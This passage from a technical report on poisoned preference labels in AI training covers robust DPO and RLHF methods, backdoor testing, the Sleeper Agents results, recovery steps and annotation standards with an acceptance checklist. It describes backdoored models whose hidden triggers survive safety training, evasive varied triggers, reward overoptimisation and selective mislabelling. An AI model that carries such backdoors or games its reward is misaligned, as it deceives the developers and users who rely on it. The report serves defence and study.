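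| Attack | Without trimming | Softer version | Full trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the highest-scoring comparisons | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.018 |
| Aims at a model the attacker has chosen | 0.130 | 0.123 | 0.118 |

All the models in the second row also had a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Full trimming almost eliminated the effect of the first attack, which targets exactly the comparisons that trimming removes. It reduced the distance by only 9% against the second attack.

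In tests on three datasets, the versions with the penalty did better than ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of the labels were false. At lower rates, the harm from losing data and adding the penalty could outweigh the benefit, and the attacks described earlier in this report mostly used 0.5% to 5%. Trimming also removes the pairs whose answers differ most, which could include clear choices between a refusal and dangerous instructions. If the attacker flips more than K labels, the mathematical guarantee no longer holds. The main experiments used a simple model on top of fixed text features, so they are weak evidence about a full language model.

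*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers a stronger attacker, who sees the whole dataset and can change any share ε of it, including the answers. Its method fits a reward model, keeps the share 1 − ε of comparisons that fit the model best, and refits the model to those. It repeats the selection and refitting until the fit barely improves, then trains the main model cautiously, allowing for error in the estimated rewards.

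They prove limits on how much performance the final model can lose. If the data cover every kind of situation well, the limit grows almost in proportion to ε, the share of false labels. Under weaker conditions, it grows with √ε or with the fourth root of ε. Reducing ε from 8% to 0.5% would cut the limit to roughly a sixteenth in the best case, a quarter with √ε, and a half with the fourth root. These results are for a simplified linear setting. They also limit only the average loss, so the model could still do badly on a rare subject. If two thirds of the labels on that subject are false, the honest labels may fit worst.

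### Groups of reward models

If a reward model has learnt an error, reinforcement learning can exploit it, so that the main model's scores keep rising while its answers get worse. This problem is known as overoptimisation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent it by training five reward models and combining their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models.

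One study used a larger reward model in place of human annotators and falsified 25% of its labels at random. Groups of reward models improved the result by up to about 75% over a single reward model when the main model wrote many answers and kept the highest-scoring one, compared with about 30% when the labels were clean. Averaging the group's scores still allowed overoptimisation with false labels, but using the lowest score or penalising disagreement between the reward models prevented it. With PPO, these two methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, which did not noticeably reduce performance. The developer has to train and run five reward models instead of one, and using the lowest score can make training too cautious.

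Disagreement among the five models is weaker protection against a hostile annotator. All five trained on the same labels and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. A consistent set of false labels would therefore probably mislead them all in the same way.

A developer could instead train each of the five reward models on labels from a different group of annotators. Using the lowest score would then prevent one corrupted model from raising the scores of dangerous answers, but that model could still lower the scores of good ones. Using the median would protect against both unless colluders corrupted three of the groups. However, each model would have only a fifth of the data, and Coste and colleagues gave every model all the data because models trained on less perform worse.

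### Limiting what an annotator gains by lying

Some annotators may exaggerate their views to influence the model, not to damage it. A training method is strategy-proof if no annotator can get a model they like better by lying about their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two existing methods for combining different people's preferences are not strategy-proof.

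In one of their examples, annotator 1 cares only about one quality, say accuracy, and annotator 2 only about another, say friendliness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on friendliness. If both annotators are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the method chooses A. But annotator 1 can pretend to dislike friendliness as much as they like accuracy. This lowers A's apparent total to 0.5, so B wins with 0.75. The lie raises annotator 1's satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers annotator 2's from 0.5 to 0.

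In the worst case, a single annotator who lies can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, a strictly strategy-proof method, under which nobody can gain by lying, can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. With 40 annotators, that is 2.5%. The reason comes from voting theory, where a rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one voter or always choose between the same two options.

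They therefore propose a method that only approximately removes the gain from lying. It estimates each annotator's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. Using the median limits the influence of an extreme lie. If four annotators give friendliness a weight of 1 and a fifth claims −21, the average is −3.4 but the median is still 1.

If each annotator supplies n labels and the model has d features, the limit on what an annotator can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), and the limit on the method's error is roughly proportional to

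√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Adding annotators reduces the first term but increases the second unless each person also labels much more. With 40 annotators, 2,500 labels each and 4,096 features, √(d/n) is about 1.3 and the second term multiplies it by 40, so the guarantee is of little use at that size. It would be more informative for a model with a few dozen features, such as separate ratings for accuracy, tone and safety.

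| Method | What it protects against | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | Random flips | 1.6 times the data at 10% flips, 25 times at 40% | Flips concentrated on one subject |
| Trimmed DPO | Flips with a large impact | Lost data; can do worse than ordinary DPO when few labels are false | The developer has to know the maximum number of flips |
| Corruption-robust RLHF | Any change to a limited share of the data | The possible loss grows with that share, sometimes quickly | Guarantees only for simplified models |
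| Groups of reward models | Random errors, overoptimisation | Several models to train and run | The same false labels reach every model |
| Median over annotators | Individuals who exaggerate | Many more labels per person | Colluders, and subjects with few annotators |

These methods are a second layer of protection. It makes sense to try robust DPO or a group of reward models on an ordinary project, because its labels are certain to include careless errors. None of the methods replaces checking each sensitive subject separately.

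### What tests of the finished model can show

Testing can't prove that a model will never give a dangerous answer. Suppose a tester asks 2,300 questions about medicines and gets no dangerous answers. The tester can be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous answers is below about 0.13%, but only for questions like the ones in the test. The result gives no information about a backdoor whose trigger didn't appear in any of the questions.

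Trying every possible trigger is impractical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens, and testing a million a second would take about a billion years. A tester needs something to narrow the search, such as a suspicious phrase in the labels, an unusual pattern inside the model or an earlier version of the model for comparison.

For a competition at the SaTML security conference in 2024, organisers including Rando and Tramèr used poisoned RLHF data to plant a different trigger in each of five Llama 2 models. The contestants knew that every model had a backdoor and searched for a short string that would make it give harmful answers. The best teams found strings that worked well, but none worked better than the planted triggers. The winning team narrowed its search by comparing how the models represented tokens numerically, because training had changed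 the representations of the trigger's tokens more than those of other tokens.

An ordinary tester doesn't have five versions of the same model with different backdoors and may not know whether there is a backdoor. But a developer can make similar comparisons possible by saving a copy of the model before training it on each batch of annotations.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

Later safety training may not remove a backdoor that nobody has found. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, mainly at Anthropic, tested this on models they had deliberately given backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. The researchers then applied three common kinds of safety training: imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they looked for prompts that produced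 bad behaviour and trained the model to behave well on them.

The backdoors survived safety training and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could make them harder to detect, because the models learnt to recognise the trigger more precisely and behaved well on prompts that only resembled it. A model that behaves well after safety training may therefore still have a backdoor. The researchers planted these backdoors using many written examples, so the study doesn't show that a few hundred false preference labels would produce one as persistent.

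In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner for detecting poisoned models. It gets a model to reproduce parts of its poisoned training examples and uses them to reconstruct likely triggers. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger in advance but does need the model's files. The method works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A universal jailbreak is harder to detect because the harmful answer is different for every request.

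A backdoor is harder to remove when its trigger varies. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that triggers made of varied paraphrases withstood most existing defences better than fixed phrases did. They claim no clear advantage for varied triggers against latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training instead of its input. A developer can reasonably use these methods to look for a backdoor or reduce its effect, but none of this work justifies declaring a model free of backdoors.

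### Recovering from a bad annotator or a breach

Discovering a hostile annotator or an intruder gives the developer a clue that ordinary testing lacks. The response has five steps. If a live model is already causing serious harm, the developer should restrict or withdraw it before starting these steps.

1. Freeze the data. The developer stops every training run that uses the affected dataset and saves read-only copies of the labels, guidelines, logs and model versions where the platform's administrators can't change them. Nobody should delete the suspect labels yet, because they are evidence and the later comparisons need them.

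2. Identify every affected item and model. For an annotator, this includes the labels they entered, the work they reviewed, and any gold items or rubrics they wrote. For a breached platform, it includes everything stored or changed between the last trusted copy and the repair, whoever's name is on it. The developer then traces the data forwards. The labels may have trained a reward model, which scored the answers of a chat model, which in turn wrote 50,000 demonstrations for the next version. Deleting the original labels would leave those demonstrations in place.

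3. Retrain without that source and compare. Training should restart from the last version that used neither the suspect data nor anything derived from it. With RLHF, the developer has to replace the reward model as well as the main model. There is normally no need to repeat the expensive first training on internet text. All other settings should stay the same, so that any difference is easier to explain.

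4. Test the behaviours most likely to be affected. The tests should cover the subjects the suspect labelled and any phrase that is unusually common in prompts they wrote. They should also cover some unrelated subjects, because bad written answers can change a model's behaviour more widely. The people who judge the answers should not know which version produced them.

5. Decide on rollback. This depends on how serious the possible harm is, whether an earlier version is free of the suspect data, and what faults that version would bring back. If the harm could be severe and a clean earlier version exists, the developer should restore it while retraining continues. A developer that has released a model for download can't recall every copy, so it needs to warn users and publish a replacement.

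### Why retraining is the stronger remedy

Further fine-tuning on good answers takes less compute than retraining, but it mainly changes behaviour on prompts like those in the new data. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, fine-tuning is unlikely to change what the model does when the trigger appears, as the experiments with written answers showed.

Unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never trained on particular items. The developer has to know which items to remove, and with large models the result is normally only approximate. The model may stop showing the unwanted behaviour in tests but keep some of what it learnt from those items. Unlearning the labels in the main model also does not change the reward model or any model-written data.

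Retraining avoids having to find and reverse these effects, because the new model never trains on the suspect labels. But it removes only the sources the developer knows about. If the suspect had an undetected accomplice, the accomplice's labels will affect the new model too. Fine-tuning is still useful against a known fault while retraining is under way.

### A suspect who supplied 500 of 100,000 labels

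Suppose a developer trained a model on 100,000 preference labels and now suspects one annotator, who supplied 500 of them, including 100 about medicines. The developer can compare the current model with one retrained without those 500 labels, but also needs control versions, because removing any 500 labels or repeating the training in a different random order changes a model slightly.

| Version | Labels removed | What it is for |
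|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Measures the current behaviour |
| Without the suspect | The suspect's 500 | Shows what changes when those labels are gone |
| Controls | 500 from other annotators, also including 100 about medicines | Show how much change to expect anyway |

If the suspect's labels were no different from anyone else's, the version trained without them would have only a one in 20 chance of being safer than all 19 controls. Training 20 full models may cost too much, so the developer can first make this comparison with reward models, which are cheaper, and train a few main models only if the scores on medicines look unusual.

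The test also has to be large enough. The developer needs about 2,300 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in dangerous answers from 1% to 2%, and about 43,000 to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2%. Differences between training runs would increase both figures.

Suppose the original model gives 46 dangerous answers to 2,300 questions about medicines, the version trained without the suspect's labels gives 23, and the controls give between 38 and 52. The suspect's labels have then probably made the model more dangerous. The developer should withdraw the original, although the result doesn't prove that the suspect intended harm.

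Now imagine that the original gives 25 dangerous answers, the version without the suspect gives 23, and the controls give between 18 and 30. This null result means that the labels probably did not double the rate of dangerous answers to questions of this kind. It doesn't mean that the labels were honest, because 500 false labels may be too few to change the model noticeably. The result also leaves several other possibilities open:

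- The labels may have had a smaller effect, or affected a subject that the test didn't cover.
- An accomplice's labels may still be in every version, so that all of them share the same fault.
- The model from which all the versions started may have trained on the suspect's earlier work.
- A backdoor may exist whose trigger was in none of the questions.

If the suspect also wrote prompts, the developer can investigate the last possibility by looking for phrases that are much more common in the suspect's prompts than in other people's, then adding them to the test questions. If one phrase makes the original model give dangerous answers 60% of the time and the retrained version only 1%, that is strong evidence of a backdoor. Finding no such phrase is weaker evidence of safety, because the trigger could be a writing style or a phrase reworded each time.

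A null result weakens the case for an urgent rollback, but the developer should still exclude the 500 labels from future training. Replacing them at $1 to $10 each would cost $500 to $5,000.

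## Judging an annotation operation against published standards

Requesters can't watch most of a vendor's work, so they need a list of controls to inspect before they accept a delivery. Most published guidance on AI security covers training data in general and gives little space to labels, but China has a national standard specifically for annotation in generative AI. It is a good starting point for the list, although a vendor could meet every requirement and still deliver poisoned labels.

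### China's annotation standard

The final text is SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能数据标注安全规范* (2025) ("Cybersecurity technology: security specification for generative AI data annotation", GB/T 45674-2025). It has applied since 1 November 2025. It is addressed to organisations that run annotation projects, and requesters and outside assessors can also use it for inspections. It aims to prevent problems such as data theft, leaks and poisoning.

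The organiser must regularly assess the security of the labelling platform, fix any flaws and keep records of both. The platform must log user and system activity in enough detail to trace how the data changed. If annotators work together on one site, the organiser must control who enters the area. If they work elsewhere, the organiser must secure each person's device and network connection, which is demanding for a vendor with hundreds of freelancers on their own computers.

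The annotation rules must state the aim, the data format, the method and the quality measures. Safety annotations need separate rules from those for functional annotations, which teach a model to carry out ordinary tasks. The rules must include examples of wrong annotations and explain what to do if a security incident occurs during annotation.

Annotators must complete training and pass a test on the law, the annotation rules, the tools, risk recognition and data handling. The organiser must repeat the training and test periodically or after a major rule change, and suspend or remove people who fail. Nobody may both annotate and review the same task. When someone leaves or loses their qualification, the organiser must withdraw their access to the platform and the data at the same time.

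At least one reviewer must approve every safety annotation. The organiser must also verify the results. Either a random sample goes to people who took no part in the batch, or software checks the results first and people then sample its findings. Every batch of functional annotations needs a manual spot check. If the organiser corrects an annotation, it must record the old and new versions, who made each one and when, and then have the correction checked.

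### What changed from the 2024 draft

The first section of this report took its examples from a 2024 draft of this standard. CSET's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications (Draft for Feedback)* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, makes it possible to compare the draft with the final text in detail:

| Provision | 2024 draft | Final standard |
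|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of safety annotations | 30% of fine-tuning annotations (recommended) | 3% of all annotations (recommended) |
| Minimum number for each safety risk | None | 200 (recommended) |
| Failure rate at which a batch of safety annotations becomes void | Over 5% | Over 5% |
| Separation of roles on one task | Nobody may hold two roles | The annotator and the reviewer must be different people |
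| Annotators' access to data | Only the tasks assigned to them | No equivalent rule |
| How an assessor judges annotators | Interviews, questions and a review of their work | Records of training, tests and work |

The standard kept the 5% limit but dropped the 30% minimum. Dropping the minimum matters less than it seems for small datasets if the organiser also follows the new recommendation of 200 annotations for each risk. The standard refers to a list of 31 risks, so an organiser who follows the recommendation would have 6,200 safety annotations. That is 31% of a dataset of 20,000 annotations, but 6.2% of one of 100,000.

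Two of the other changes weaken protection against insiders. The same person may now both review a task and settle a dispute about it. The platform also no longer has to restrict annotators to their own tasks, even though that restriction is one of the most useful hardening steps in the section on labelling platforms.

The 5% limit gives little protection against someone who targets a single risk. Suppose a batch contains 6,200 safety annotations and an attacker falsifies all 200 that concern one risk. Even if reviewers catch every one, the failure rate is only 3.2%, so the batch remains valid. The organiser must correct the 200 annotations, but no clause requires it to count failures by annotator or subject, which would show where they came from. Any false annotations the reviewers miss count as passes, which lowers the failure rate further.

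### How an assessor applies the standard

The assessor mostly reads documents and compares them with records on the platform. In one test, the assessor instead carries out typical user actions and checks that accurate log entries appear. The operation passes in each of the four areas (platform, rules, people and verification) only if it achieves all the expected results for that area.

The expected results don't include the 3% share, the 200 annotations for each risk or the isolated storage that SAMR recommends for safety annotations, so a vendor could ignore all three recommendations and still pass.

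The method also sets no minimum sample for the assessor to inspect and does not require the assessor to insert known errors to see whether reviewers find them. An assessor using it can establish that a reviewer approved an annotation, but not that the reviewer read it carefully.

### The standards for services and training data

A second standard, GB/T 45654-2025, covers companies that offer generative AI to the public. It took effect on the same day as the annotation standard, and CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is an English translation of the final text. Section 4.3 sets out what these companies must do about annotation:

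- Only people who have passed an assessment may annotate, and the company must reassess them periodically.
- Different people must annotate and review the same task.
- At least one reviewer must approve each safety annotation.
- The company should store safety annotations separately, though this is only a recommendation.

The service standard is more specific than the annotation standard about how to check some of this. An assessor must look at at least ten sets of task records to confirm that annotators and reviewers are different people. Isolated storage is an optional item in the assessment. Outside section 4.3, the service standard also requires companies to check their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find. The assessor looks for a technical plan and records of these checks, but those documents can't show that the checks would detect an unknown trigger.

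A third standard, SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), or GB/T 45652-2025, covers training data and is the most explicit of the three about poisoned labels. It recommends checking for mislabelled items that an attacker has added to make a model worse in general, and for items with special features that make it fail on particular inputs. These checks are also optional in the assessment. However, developers must keep training batches separate and mark them so that they can trace the contents. A developer who later discovers a hostile annotator needs this information to find the affected models.

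### Recommended standards with a political idea of safety

All three are recommended standards, as the "T" in "GB/T" indicates. *GB/T 45674-2025*, a catalogue entry from a company that sells translated standards, lists the annotation standard as recommended and currently valid. Following it is therefore voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

Although these standards are only "recommended", they may have more influence in practice. The service standard supports the filing and registration of AI services that can influence public opinion. CECC's *面向人工智能的数据标注合规指南* (2025), a draft industry guide to compliance in AI data annotation, cites the annotation standard as an essential reference. However, CSET (2025) considers it unclear how far Chinese companies will follow the standards as they rush to develop new models.

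These standards use the Chinese word 安全, which can mean safety or security, broadly enough to include political censorship. One of the annotation standard's examples of a safety annotation is an answer explaining that a perpetual motion machine is impossible. The service standard's list of 31 risks includes discrimination, invasion of privacy and serious scientific errors, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image and damage to national unity.

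The rules can therefore introduce bias even if every annotator is honest. For example, reviewers may reject an accurate answer about a political event because it makes the government look bad. An auditor checking the work against the standard would count that rejection as correct.

Forbidden content also has harsher consequences than factual mistakes. If a spot check of functional annotations finds inaccurate content, the organiser must relabel it, but if the check finds illegal or harmful content, which includes the political risks, the organiser must discard the whole batch. This gives vendors a strong reason to make annotators overcautious on political subjects.

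A requester elsewhere can keep the controls and substitute its own list of risks. The list determines which subjects need safety annotations and which answers fail review, but the requirements for keeping logs, running tests, using separate reviewers and removing access promptly work with any list. Someone outside the team that wrote the new list should also check it for bias, since a company may be tempted to classify criticism of its products as unsafe.

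### Guidance from the United States, OWASP and the EU

Outside China, the main documents concentrate on data and attacks, so they are less useful for judging annotators.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on machine learning in its report AI 100-2. For models that predict a category or number, it distinguishes attackers who control the labels from those who can change only the rest of an example. The second kind of attack is called clean-label poisoning, and Wan and colleagues' correctly labelled texts about James Bond are an example. A reviewer therefore has to ask who can change prompts and answers, as well as who can change labels. NIST leaves attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to ordinary cybersecurity. It also warns that many defences against poisoning have worked in experiments but have no mathematical guarantee, so new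 attacks may defeat them.

*AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and international partners. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. According to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, the guidance focuses on the data supply chain, maliciously altered data and data drift (change over time in the data a model receives). Annotation vendors are part of that supply chain.

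Of the recommendations reported in CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025), the most important for labels are to record where data came from, use trusted infrastructure and verify revisions with digital signatures. Like the hashes described earlier, a signature can reveal later changes to a label file, but not labels that were already false when the file was signed.

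OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, includes data and model poisoning in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. It advises developers to vet data suppliers, record where data came from and use version control to detect changes. The advice helps developers choose a vendor and check its deliveries, but offers little help with testing individual annotators.

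The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage data preparation properly, including annotation and labelling. They must also examine their data for possible biases, describe their labelling procedures in the technical documentation and, where appropriate, take measures against data poisoning. The Act sets no limit on labelling errors and no test for annotators. Its duties start on different dates for different kinds of high-risk system, so a reviewer should check which date applies.

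### An acceptance checklist

The checklist below combines these requirements with the controls from earlier sections. The threats it lists come from the threat table near the start of the report, and the last column shows which tests go further than the Chinese standards.

| Document or test | What a pass looks like | Threat | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live session with ten annotators chosen by the reviewer | Each person matches the account's identity record and can do the task | Rented or duplicate accounts | Stricter |
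| Training and test records | Everyone passed before their first task and again after the last major rule change | Careless or unqualified annotators | Annotation standard |
| Annotation rules and their edit history | Safety rules are separate and include borderline cases; a named person approved each change | Shared bias, tampering with rules | Partly annotation standard; edit history is stricter |
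| At least ten sets of task records | The annotator and the reviewer are always different people | Annotators who approve their own work | Service standard |
| List of recent leavers, compared with active accounts | No leaver has a working login, session or API key | Dismissed annotators, stolen accounts | Annotation standard |
| Latest security assessment and the platform's version number | The vendor has fixed every serious flaw or blocked access to it | Outside intruders | Annotation standard |
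| Test account that changes its own label, then tries to change someone else's | The log shows the first change correctly; the platform refuses the second | Intruders, hostile annotators | Log test from the annotation standard; second attempt is stricter |
| Storage settings for safety annotations | Separate storage, with its own keys and a short list of users | Intruders, vendor insiders | Recommended in both standards; keys and user list are stricter |
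| Review record for every safety annotation | No annotation lacks a named reviewer | Careless or hostile annotators | Both standards |
| Review failures by batch, annotator and subject | At most 5% of the batch's safety annotations fail, and no person or subject is far above similar work | Hostile or biased annotators | 5% limit from the annotation standard; breakdown is stricter |
| 50 subtle errors that the requester adds before review | Reviewers catch at least 45 | Careless or dishonest reviewers | Stricter |
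| Delivered labels, compared with copies made when annotators submitted them | The correction records explain every difference | Vendor insiders, intruders | Partly annotation standard; independent copies are stricter |
| One delivered batch, traced forwards by the requester | The requester can name every model that trained on it | Damage from any source that comes to light later | Training-data standard |

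The reviewer should choose the people, tasks and dates to inspect, and give the vendor as little notice as possible. If the vendor chooses them, the reviewer will see its best work. Many of these checks depend on the vendor's own records, so the reviewer should also confirm some of those records independently, for example by asking an annotator when they were last tested.

Deliberately added errors are the best test of whether review works. They should resemble the mistakes the requester fears most, such as a plausible but dangerous dose, and reviewers should not know which items contain them. If reviewers catch 45 out of 50, the requester can be 95% confident that they catch at least about 80% of such errors. The requester must remove all 50 items before training, including those the reviewers corrected, because the corrections may contain new mistakes.

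If one annotator's test is a week overdue, the failure is minor, and the vendor can arrange a test and recheck that person's recent work. It is more serious if an ordinary account can change other people's labels. The requester should then keep the whole delivery out of training until it knows how far the problem extends. If reviewers miss too many of the errors added to test them, their earlier approvals are unreliable too, and those batches need to be checked again.

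### A qualified annotator who mislabels selectively

The most important gap is that the checks can miss an annotator who knows the right answers and falsifies only a few. Suppose a doctor passes the identity check, the training and the test. She completes 480 of her 500 tasks honestly, but gives subtly wrong advice about one drug in the other 20. The log correctly records that an authorised account entered all 500 answers, and someone else reviews each one.

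If reviewers reject half of the false answers, the doctor has ten failures, or 2% of her work, which may be no worse than an honest colleague's rate. The breakdown by subject helps only if the subjects are narrow enough. If the platform groups the drug with 180 of her other answers about medicines, the group's failure rate is 5%, compared with 50% for the drug alone. If the reviewers know too little about the drug to recognise any of the false answers, every figure looks normal.

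None of the Chinese standards has a test designed to expose someone like this. For subjects where a mistake could seriously harm someone, the best additional check is to have a second expert from another vendor answer the same prompts without seeing the first answers. A third expert can then judge any important differences. This more than doubles the cost on those subjects, so most requesters could afford it for only a small part of the data. It would also miss a false answer if the second expert made the same mistake.

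The Chinese standards leave several other gaps:

- They require annotators to pass a test, but have no specific rule for checking that the person who passed is the one doing the work.
- They don't require the platform to assign reviewers at random, so an annotator may be able to send false labels to an accomplice for review.
- The annotation standard doesn't require a copy of the logs outside the platform administrators' control.
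- Software may create the labels and also do the first round of checking. If the same model does both, it may approve its own mistakes, and a small human sample could miss them.

Votes from chatbot users are another weak point. The training-data standard requires a developer to record a user's identifier and permission when it collects their data for training. This helps an investigator find other votes from the same account, but it doesn't show whether one person controls several accounts or whether the votes are honest. A requester that trains on user votes also needs to limit how much any account, or group of related accounts, can contribute on each subject.
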